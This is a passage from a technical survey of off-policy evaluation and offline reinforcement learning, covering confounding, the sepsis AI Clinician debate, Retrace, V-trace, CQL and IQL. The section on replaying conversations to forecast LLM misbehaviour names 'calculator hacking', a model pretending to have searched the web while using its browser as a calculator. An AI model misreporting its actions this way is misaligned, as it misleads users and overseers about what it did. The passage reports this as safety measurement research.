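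Jiang and Li also used such limits to choose between policies in Mountain Car. They kept the old policy unless a candidate's lower limit was higher. The doubly robust version led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, which rejected good policies that differed too much from the old one. They repeated the test with candidates deliberately trained to perform badly. With 5,000 episodes and the same level of caution, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling.

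### Hidden confounding

All these calculations assume that the log contains whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. That assumption would fail if the old assistant didn't choose at random but asked questions mainly about easy tasks, and nobody logged the difficulty.

| Task | Edits | Success after an edit | Questions | Success after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 85% | 90 | 85% |
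| Hard | 450 | 35% | 10 | 35% |
| All | 900 | 60% | 100 | 80% |

The bottom row is the log the developers have been using. Within each kind of task, asking makes no difference, so every policy would succeed 62% of the time. But without the difficulty column, importance weighting and the direct method both estimate the new policy's success rate at 70%. The doubly robust estimator does too, because the reward model and the propensities lack the same variable. The average weight is still 1, so that check doesn't reveal the error. A larger log would make the developers more confident in the wrong estimate.

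If the log had recorded difficulty, the developers could have used separate propensities for easy and hard tasks, and the weighted estimate would have been 62%. But the old assistant asked about only 10 of the 460 hard tasks, so each of those 10 sessions would have had a large weight of 23.

An automated assistant can avoid the problem by choosing partly at random and recording the probabilities it used. The problem is much harder to avoid when the behaviour policy is a person, who may act on unrecorded information.

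### The sepsis case

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became a test case for this kind of evaluation. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which used intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 treatments in each. It made a new recommendation every four hours and was rewarded for patient survival at 90 days.

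Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how easily such an evaluation can mislead. Three of them, including Komorowski, also co-wrote the later AI Clinician paper. The team used records of 19,275 sepsis patients and trained its own policies, with the same 25 treatments as the AI Clinician.

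Some of those policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat such patients aggressively and many still die, so the algorithm selected a rarely used alternative as potentially better. The policies also depended on how patients were grouped into states. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a grouping of patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

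They then tested several estimators on a policy with 750 states, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100 and discounting over time. The physicians' own policy was worth about 30. The direct method valued the learned policy at about 70, although a policy with no deaths would score only 50. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Self-normalised per-decision weights gave plausible values, but a policy of never giving either treatment scored highest.

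The last result arises because a policy that always withholds treatment matches only the records of patients who received none, and those patients were less ill. The evaluation of the learned policy also depended on an unusual group. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all test patients. Even a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

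Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician in 2019, finding that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients and that the same bias doesn't explain their own result. They argued that such a bias would make their system mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action.

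This reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients who matched its recommendations were typical. Coverage of 5% in a state is also low when a whole sequence has to match. Even if doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time, only one patient in about 8,000 would match over 13 intervals. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their simulated patients died at almost exactly the observed rate, 22.47% against 22.5%. But that simulation followed the doctors' policy, so it is little evidence of the model's accuracy under the new one.

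They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and said the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment without prospective tests. Small samples are still a problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of sedation in intensive care, reports an effective sample size of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. Its authors call this too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

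### Replaying past conversations

Developers of language models, unlike hospitals, can test what a new policy would do in an old situation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples a user's message from a recent conversation and deletes everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

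Replay takes its states from the behaviour policy and its actions from the target policy. Because the target policy generates new actions, they need no importance weights, and the old model need not have tried them. But users never respond to these new replies, so a grader can judge only the replies themselves. Replay could show that the new coding assistant asks more questions, but not whether those questions lead to more solved problems.

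Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before looking at the results. Across three releases, they compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the existing tests in 7.

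Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would be the same as the previous model's. It was more useful for categories whose rates changed substantially, where it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

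To test whether the earlier turns, written by the old model, were the main source of error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations and compared the results with its actual behaviour. Most of the largest errors remained, which pointed to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

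That finding applies to closely related models, and a bigger change in behaviour could make the earlier turns matter much more. Suppose the new coding assistant gives up 20% of the time after asking two questions in a row. Only 1% of the old sessions open with two questions in a row, so replay would predict that the assistant gives up in 0.2% of sessions. But the new assistant would open 25% of its sessions that way, so the true figure would be 5%. Weighting the old conversations could correct this, but it would bring back the variance that replay avoids.

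Agents add another difficulty because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no extra information, a detector model trying to pick out the real session was wrong 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the detector was wrong 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The detector's failure to tell real sessions from simulated ones is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of how agents behave after release.

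Most outside researchers can't repeat these tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they don't have access to private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Even a developer with full access will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, since a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

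## Learning values from replayed experience

Importance weights become too variable to be useful over long episodes because each decision multiplies them by another ratio. Q-learning avoids that product by learning from one step at a time. Each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of which policy chose the action. A learner can therefore keep old steps and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Lin described it in 1992, and it became popular again after DeepMind used it in DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play many Atari games.

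### One cycle of Q-learning with replay

Take the earlier example in which the coding assistant reads the repository and then edits or asks. One cycle has four steps:

1. **Store.** The system saves the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer, discarding the oldest one if the buffer is full.
2. **Sample.** Later, perhaps after thousands of updates, the learner draws a random batch that includes this transition.
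3. **Compute the target.** The learner calculates the Q-learning target, y = r + γ max Q(s′,·), from its current estimates. Here it is 0.8, as before.
4. **Update.** The learner moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards y. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 0.62 becomes 0.638.

The update needs no importance weight because Q(s,a) is the value of an action the assistant has already taken. The old policy affected how often that action appears in the buffer, but the reward and next state that follow it depend only on the environment. The old and current policies would choose different next actions, so the learner selects the next action using its own estimates instead of reading it from the buffer. This reasoning fails if the environment has changed since the transition was stored. The update also doesn't prevent the learner from overestimating actions that are missing from the data, which the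 next section discusses.

Replay reduces the amount of new data a learner needs because each transition contributes to several updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes DQN experiments in which the buffer held a million transitions and the learner drew 32 of them after every four actions, so it used each transition about eight times on average. The learner gains less from using one transition eight times than from eight new transitions, because the reward and next state are the same each time.

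### Why value estimates can diverge

Changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states. Raising its estimate for one state can therefore also raise its estimate for the next state, which the first state's target depends on. Function approximation (replacing the table with something like a network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning can together make estimates grow without limit, so Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination the deadly triad.

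A two-state example, adapted from one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997, is enough to show this. The first state always leads to the second. The second repeats with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single weight, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w.

With γ = 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, and the update is

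w ← w + α(1.98w − w) = (1 + 0.98α)w

Each update moves w towards its target but moves the target almost twice as far, so w keeps growing. If α is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and w grows from 1 to more than 11,000 after 100 updates.

Each update to the second state pulls w back towards zero, multiplying it by about 0.956 on average. An on-policy learner visits the second state ten times for each visit to the first, so over a typical episode w shrinks by about 30%. But if the learner updates both states equally often, w grows by 5% with each pair of updates.

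Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. If each state had its own table entry, raising the first state's estimate would not change its target. If the targets were complete returns instead of bootstrapped estimates, they would always be zero. If the data were on-policy, the second state would get enough updates to correct the first state's estimate. Baird had already published a counterexample of this kind in 1995.

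DQN's main defence is a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. In the two-state example, this slows the growth of w but doesn't stop it. If the learner updates only the first state, w rises to 1.98 times the copied weight and stays there until the next copy, after which it rises by the same factor again.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several methods with linear value estimates converge if they combine a modified target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the example, adding a penalty of ηw² to the squared error makes w settle at 1.98/(1 + η) times the copied weight, so w shrinks from one copy to the next if η is above 0.98. The same penalty would also pull a correct, non-zero value towards zero, so the estimates converge to somewhat biased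 values.

Other researchers changed the update itself. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) describes gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two most important solutions for evaluating a policy. But in 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues noted that practitioners had not widely adopted such remedies and that most did not extend to neural networks.

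### How often deep networks diverged

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to know why DQN worked despite combining all three ingredients. They trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond that limit.

No run produced unbounded estimates, but soft divergence was common, affecting 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. Many estimates quickly passed a million and then fell back below 100. Agents with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse, although some played reasonably well, probably because their estimates were too high but still ranked the actions correctly.

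Target networks reduced divergence. Double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, also helped, and about 10% of runs diverged when the value came from the target network. Waiting longer before bootstrapping reduced ordinary Q-learning's divergence rate from 94% of runs with one step to 21% with ten. Larger networks played better than small ones but diverged more often, in 67% of runs compared with 53%.

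These results are now mostly of historical interest. The largest networks had only 512 hidden units, and the agents kept playing, so they could discover that an overestimated action was bad. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns of the deadly triad.

### Multi-step returns and Retrace

Waiting longer before bootstrapping also speeds up learning. If a session has 50 decisions and only the last one earns a reward, one-step updates move information about that reward back one decision at a time. An n-step return adds up n logged rewards before bootstrapping, so it moves the information back n decisions at once.

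But the later rewards depend on what the behaviour policy did. If the assistant reads the repository and then edits or asks, the two-step return for reading averages 0.62, which is its value under the behaviour policy, instead of 0.70, its value under the new policy. Importance weights would correct this but would bring back the product of ratios.

Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, limits each ratio. It changes Q(s₀,a₀) in proportion to

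δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …

where

δ_t = r_t + γ Σₐ π(a|s_{t+1}) Q(s_{t+1},a) − Q(s_t,a_t)

c_t = λ · min(1, π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t))

Each δ is a one-step error, the difference between a target and the current estimate. The first error isn't multiplied by a weight, for the same reason that one-step Q-learning needs none. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count.

No factor c can exceed 1, so their product can't grow as more decisions are included. With λ = 1, an edit by the assistant has a factor of 0.556, and a question's factor is truncated from 5 to 1. The average factor is 0.6, so after ten decisions the average product is about 0.006. Retrace avoids the noise of untruncated weights by almost ignoring errors many decisions later when the policies differ. When the policies are the same and λ is 1, every factor is 1 and the learner uses the whole return.

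Capping the weights doesn't make the estimate wrong here, as it did in the earlier evaluation methods, because once the Q estimates are correct, every δ averages zero whatever its weight. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a table of values, each round of expected updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, however different the two policies are. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) shows that capping the weights at 1 also removes an exponentially large factor from the variance.

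An older method, tree-backup, has the same guarantee but multiplies the weight at each step by the target policy's probability of the action taken, instead of by a ratio. If both policies choose evenly between two actions, tree-backup halves the weight at every step even though the policies match. Munos and colleagues tested Retrace and tree-backup on 60 Atari games with replay. Both learned much faster than one-step Q-learning and kept their lead. Retrace had the best score on 30 games and tree-backup on 15.

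### V-trace

Many systems learn V(s), the value of a state, instead of Q(s,a). Because V averages over the policy's actions, even a one-step update now needs a weight. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed V-trace for this case. In IMPALA, a DeepMind system, many actors play with copies of the policy while a central learner updates it, so the data are usually several updates old. The target for the state at time s is

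v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^{t−s} (c_s · … · c_{t−1}) ρ_t [ r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ]

where x_t is the state at time t and the sum runs over the next n steps. Both c_t and ρ_t are the ratio π/μ, capped at c̄ and ρ̄ respectively.

The two caps do different jobs. Lowering c̄ reduces noise and changes how fast the learner converges, but not the answer it converges to. Lowering ρ̄ changes the answer. With a table of values, V-trace converges to the value of a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to

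min( ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x) )

For the coding assistant with ρ̄ = 1, these numbers are 0.5 for editing and 0.1 for asking. V-trace therefore estimates the value of a policy that asks one time in six. That value is 0.633, closer to the old policy's 0.62 than to the new policy's 0.70. Raising ρ̄ to 2 gives 0.66, matching the capped, self-normalised weights in the earlier section, and raising it to 5 gives 0.70. In Espeholt and colleagues' tests of 1, 10 and 100, the lowest cap worked best, so the reduction in noise outweighed the added bias.

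They also tested replay on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, drawing half of each training batch from a buffer. The table shows final scores, averaged over the three best of 24 settings.

| Task | V-trace | V-trace with replay | No correction | No correction with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 47.1 | 40.3 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 34.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
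| Goal locations | 229.2 | 250.8 | 94.9 | 85.0 |
| Seek and avoid | 43.8 | 46.9 | 16.1 | 11.2 |

Replay raised every score with V-trace, by at most about 10%, and lowered every score without a correction. A simpler method applied one-step weights to the policy updates and left the value estimates uncorrected. It did better than V-trace on the water maze, but on most of the other tasks it fell further behind once replay made the data older.

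The shrinking product of c factors is a bigger problem when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *BRACE* that V-trace therefore does not transfer to language-model agents.

### Does more data help on long tasks?

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether value learning improves steadily with data, in which case a large enough log could eventually solve very hard problems. They used four simulated robotics tasks (moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a giant maze) and generated up to a billion transitions for each, 1,000 times the usual amount. They also made the problem easier than it would be in practice by giving the learners exact state information instead of images and removing goals that might lie outside the distribution of the training data.

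One study trained three offline reinforcement learning methods and one imitation method on logs of 1 million to 1 billion transitions. All four methods failed completely on the cube task, and on the other three tasks their success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters, about 35 times its original size, helped on some tasks but not enough to solve all four, and training it took eight days.

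Park and colleagues attribute the problem to long horizons. A bootstrapped target includes the error in the estimate it uses, and the next update passes that error further back. They tested this with a "combination lock" of up to 4,096 states, in which the right action moves the learner forward and the wrong one returns it to the start. In the longest version, information from the end reaches the beginning after 4,096 one-step updates, or after 64 updates of 64 steps each. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 with one-step updates and 0.64 with 64-step updates.

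The one-step and 64-step learners had similar errors relative to their own targets, but the one-step learner's errors relative to the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the end. A developer watching only the training error would therefore miss the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets was enough on its own to substantially improve results on many of the robotics tasks. Splitting the policy in two, so that one part picks a nearby subgoal and the other works towards it, helped on a different set of tasks. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, combines both changes and was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks. It didn't master them all, even with a billion transitions, and more data sometimes made its results worse.

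*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), published a few months earlier, reached a more optimistic conclusion in a different setting, where off-policy learners could keep collecting data on standard simulated control tasks. It varied the updates-to-data ratio, the number of updates per new transition. Using more computation reduced the data needed to reach a given level of performance by a predictable amount, and developers could use small runs to predict how much data and computation larger runs would need. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds network size to this tradeoff. Methods that scale predictably on these tasks may still fail on much longer ones, especially when the learner can't collect new data to correct its errors.

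Researchers have also asked whether larger networks fail because of their design. *TQL* (2026) traces the failure of large transformer value networks to a collapse in their attention, the mechanism that weights each part of the input. With the collapse prevented, performance rose by 43% as the network grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, while earlier methods gained little from size. This is good evidence that design matters, but these networks were far smaller than the 591-million-parameter ones that failed for Park and colleagues. *floq* (2025) instead uses extra computation to refine each value estimate over several small steps.

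### Ways to shorten the horizon

Most later papers accept that long horizons are a problem and look for a better remedy than n-step returns, which treat the old policy's later actions as if the new policy had chosen them. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) found in its tests that 64-step learning diverged when the data contained any corruption. One-step learning tolerated the corruption, but its error grew sharply with the horizon. The paper reports that its own method stayed accurate with corrupted data and over long horizons.

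Action chunking treats several consecutive actions as one decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) learns the value Q(s, a₁, …, a_h) of a whole sequence, so each update moves information back h steps. The paper calls these estimates unbiased because the sequence is part of the input, as a single action is in ordinary Q-learning.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) qualifies this. Suppose the old coding assistant ran the tests and deployed the code only if they passed. In the log, "run the tests, then deploy" nearly always goes well, but a new assistant that committed to both actions in advance would also deploy code that failed the tests. The paper identifies when chunking is still better than n-step returns. Its method learns values for long action sequences but has the policy choose only a short one, so the policy can react sooner to what happens.

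Another approach joins short routes into longer ones. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance between two states by adding the distances to and from a state in between. In the best case, each round doubles the length of the routes the learner can evaluate, so 4,096 steps need 12 rounds instead of 4,096. On long tasks, the method performed best of those the paper compared.

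Chance can mislead a learner that looks for the shortest recorded route. If a risky route takes 5 steps one time in ten and 50 steps otherwise, its average length is 45.5 steps, but the learner will treat it as a 5-step route. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding a one-step target, which averages over what can happen next. This brings back one-step bootstrapping, but longer joins still cover most of the distance. The method had the highest average success rate on 19 simulated tasks.

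Better value estimates may not be enough. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that policies become less sensitive to their goal the further away it is, which supports Park and colleagues' decision to shorten the policy's horizon too.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness. If the coding assistant deletes a test file at the start of a session and this causes a failure 80 decisions later, no ten-decision segment contains both events. A value estimate at the end of each segment could carry information about the failure back to the deletion, provided the state still shows that the file is missing. But the learner would then be bootstrapping again and accumulating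 the errors that shorter horizons were meant to avoid.

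## Learning from a fixed log

If an offline learner overestimates an action's value, it can't correct the error by trying the action. Ordinary Q-learning therefore often fails on a fixed log, even a large one produced by a good policy.

### Overestimation through the maximum

Suppose the coding assistant reaches a state with ten possible actions, none of them in the log, and each would lead to success half the time. A neural network will still estimate a value for each one. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, each estimate will average 0.5, the true value. But Q-learning uses the highest of the ten estimates, which averages about 0.65. With 100 such actions, the highest would average about 0.75.

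The error then passes backwards through the targets. With γ = 1, a logged action that leads to this state gets a target of 0.65 instead of 0.5. If the previous state also has ten unlogged actions, and their estimates have the same scatter around 0.65, the highest averages 0.81. Over five such decisions the estimate reaches 1.27, which is impossible because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

These errors also lead to bad choices. Suppose the first state has an eleventh action that the log covers, and the learner correctly estimates its value as 0.6. It is the best action available, but about 82% of the time at least one of the other ten estimates will be above 0.6 and the learner will choose a worse action.

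Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They note that the same overestimates can help a learner that keeps acting, because they encourage it to explore unfamiliar actions. A learner restricted to a fixed log can't try those actions, so its overestimates go uncorrected.

They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their learner used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. It never controlled the robot during training, and it learned from three kinds of data:

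- all the transitions from another DDPG agent's training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety;
- the replay buffer of another DDPG agent that was training at the same time, so both agents learned from the same data;
- a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the agent that produced the data. The second test is the most revealing because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed mainly in which one chose the actions. The gap still appeared in every trial. When trained on the expert's data, the learner soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

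*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games, where the existing algorithms it tested did worse than the single policy that had produced their logs.

### Staying near logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits which actions the learner may consider. With a table of values, the only change is in the target:

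y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over actions a′ that the log contains in state s′

A robot's actions are continuous, so the log rarely contains the same one twice. For these tasks, BCQ trains a network G to generate actions like those in the log. A second network, ξ, adjusts each candidate by at most Φ, and the policy picks the candidate with the highest estimated value:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ) with the highest Q, where a₁, …, aₙ are samples from G(s)

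With one candidate action and no adjustment, BCQ is plain imitation. As the number of candidates, n, and the adjustment limit, Φ, grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also uses two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states.

BCQ was the only method in the experiments that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, although plain imitation did better when the data came from an expert. In a further test, the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ performed much better than this demonstrator after training on only 100,000 transitions.

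A drawback of BCQ is that it can't discover a good action unlike anything in the log. The learner may also have little evidence about the value of an action that is in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the table version finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, but the proof requires a deterministic environment. If the old coding assistant once rebuilt a project's configuration from scratch and succeeded by luck, the table version would value that action at 1 because of that single session.

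### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the learner consider any action but lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, so the learner minimises

α ( E_ν[Q(s,a)] − E_μ[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

The states in all three averages come from the log. As before, μ is the behaviour policy and y is the update target. CQL pushes down the values of actions drawn from ν, usually those that the current policy prefers. The term with μ pushes the values of logged actions back up, and α controls the strength of both effects.

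For the coding assistant's single decision, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(a) = (average logged reward for a) − α ( ν(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

Let ν be the new policy, which edits and asks equally often. With α = 0.02, the estimates are 0.61 for editing and 0.72 for asking, so the new policy's estimated value is 0.66, below its true value of 0.70. The estimate for editing is slightly too high. CQL allows this because it guarantees a lower bound only on the policy's average value, not on each action's value. Guaranteeing only the average makes the bound tighter than one that lowers every estimate.

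With α = 0.05, the estimates are 0.62 for editing and 0.60 for asking, so the learner would stick with editing even though asking succeeded in 80 of the 100 logged cases. CQL needs a penalty large enough to correct the overestimates but not so large that it hides real improvements. The α needed for the guarantee falls as the log grows.

When value estimates are stored in a table, the penalty would keep lowering the estimate for an action with no logged examples, because no data would counteract it. This is sensible if the action usually fails, but it means missing a good option if the action usually succeeds.

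### Never querying unlogged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the values of unlogged actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, begin with a SARSA-style update, which uses only logged actions but learns the value of the old policy. They then shift the estimate towards the best logged actions with an asymmetric loss:

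L_V = E[ |τ − 1(u<0)| · u² ], where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here 1(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Actions valued above V(s) therefore get weight τ, and those valued below it get 1 − τ. The value that minimises this loss is called an expectile.

In the coding assistant's log, 90% of the actions have a value of 0.6 and 10% have a value of 0.8. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of 0.62, which is the value SARSA would learn. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.70, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.78, close to the 0.8 that Q-learning would learn. Raising τ lets the learner approach the maximum without querying the value of any action outside the log.

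A separate loss trains Q:

L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² ]

This is an ordinary squared error, so it averages over the randomness in what happens next. Applying the asymmetric loss directly to the targets would overvalue actions that happened to have lucky outcomes.

Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate the log, weighting each action by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). With τ = 0.9 and β = 10, a logged question has a weight of 2.72 and an edit has a weight of 0.37. The resulting policy asks 45% of the time, up from 10% in the log, although always asking would be best. It falls short because it is still a reweighted copy of the old policy and can move only gradually towards a rare action. A larger β would move it further but would make training depend more heavily on a few examples.

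IQL's performance depends on its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation reduced it by 17.2%.

### Joining parts of episodes

A policy learned from a log can be better than every policy that contributed to it. Suppose that in one session an assistant immediately writes a test that reproduces the user's bug, but then edits the wrong file and fails. In another session, it wastes most of its time before writing the same test, but then finds and fixes the fault. Because the second session succeeded, value learning assigns a high value to the state both sessions share, in which a test reproduces the bug. The next update raises the value of the first session's opening, which led to that state. The learned policy can then write the test immediately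 and fix the fault, although no logged session did both.

This works only if the two states are equivalent. If the second user had also explained where the fault was, but the state didn't include that explanation, the learner would predict a success it couldn't repeat.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the process with a small U-shaped maze. Their log contained one optimal route and 99 episodes of random movement. One method estimated the old policy's values and then improved on that policy only once. Its values fell too quickly with distance from the goal, so the resulting policy was poor. IQL propagated the value of reaching the goal backward over many updates, and its estimates closely matched the optimal values.

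They also compared methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. In its AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. The logs for the larger mazes contain few or no near-optimal routes. The table shows average normalised scores, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Tasks | Imitation | Imitation of the best 10% of episodes | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 52 | 74 | 78 | 77 |
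| AntMaze (6) | 17 | 22 | 51 | 63 |
| Kitchen robot (3) | 52 | – | 48 | 53 |

Imitating the best 10% of episodes came close to full offline learning on the locomotion tasks, where the logs contain many near-optimal episodes. The same method never scored above 10 on the four medium and large mazes, while IQL scored between 40 and 71. Learning values helped little on the kitchen tasks.

More recent papers often use a newer benchmark, OGBench. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a standard set of 50 tasks, with five goals in each of ten simulated environments, half for locomotion and half for manipulating objects. The methods from 2021 are still used as building blocks, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) presents IQL's losses as background for its own method.

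### The pessimism guarantee

CQL is one example of pessimism, which means lowering the estimated values of poorly covered actions so that the learner avoids relying on them. Its justification takes only a few lines. Suppose that for every policy π the learner can calculate a lower estimate L(π) that never exceeds the true value V(π) and falls short of it by at most b(π). The margin b(π) is small if the log covers π well and large if it doesn't. If the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower estimate, then for any other policy π,

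V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ V(π) − b(π)

The first step holds because L is a lower estimate, the second because π̂ has the highest one, and the third because of the limit on the margin. In words, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers, even if the log covers many other policies badly. Cao and colleagues call this requirement single-policy coverage. A learner without protection against overestimation typically needs all-policy coverage, because one badly overestimated policy is enough to mislead it. (They also show that a shifted baseline can produce pessimism in language-model training, which a later section covers.)

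Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, calculate how large the shortfall can be for one pessimistic algorithm. They assume a finite number of states, S, and returns of at most 1. Let C be the largest ratio between the best policy's share of time on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the log. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

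V(π*) − V(π̂) ≲ √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N

where N is the number of logged transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. If the log comes entirely from the best policy, C is 1. For the coding assistant's single decision, the best policy always asks and a tenth of the log consists of questions, so C is 10. Only the ratio C/N matters here, so doubling C has the same effect as halving the log.

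The guarantee is of little use if the log covers only bad policies, since it then ensures only that the learned policy nearly matches them. It also requires valid lower estimates, which are much harder to ensure for a neural network than for a table, and hidden confounding can invalidate them.

### When imitation does as well

If an expert produced the log, a learner could copy the expert's actions. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that when C is exactly 1, no offline method can improve much on imitation without further assumptions. Imitation and other offline methods lose reward only in states missing from the log, which the log gives no information about.

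Their results favour offline learning in several other situations, including when the starting states change after the log was collected and when a task has only a few critical states, such as moving a robot across open rooms connected by narrow doorways. In an open room, many directions are good enough, and rewards help the learner recognise them, while an imitator tries to copy the expert's exact choice everywhere. This advantage disappears on a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal.

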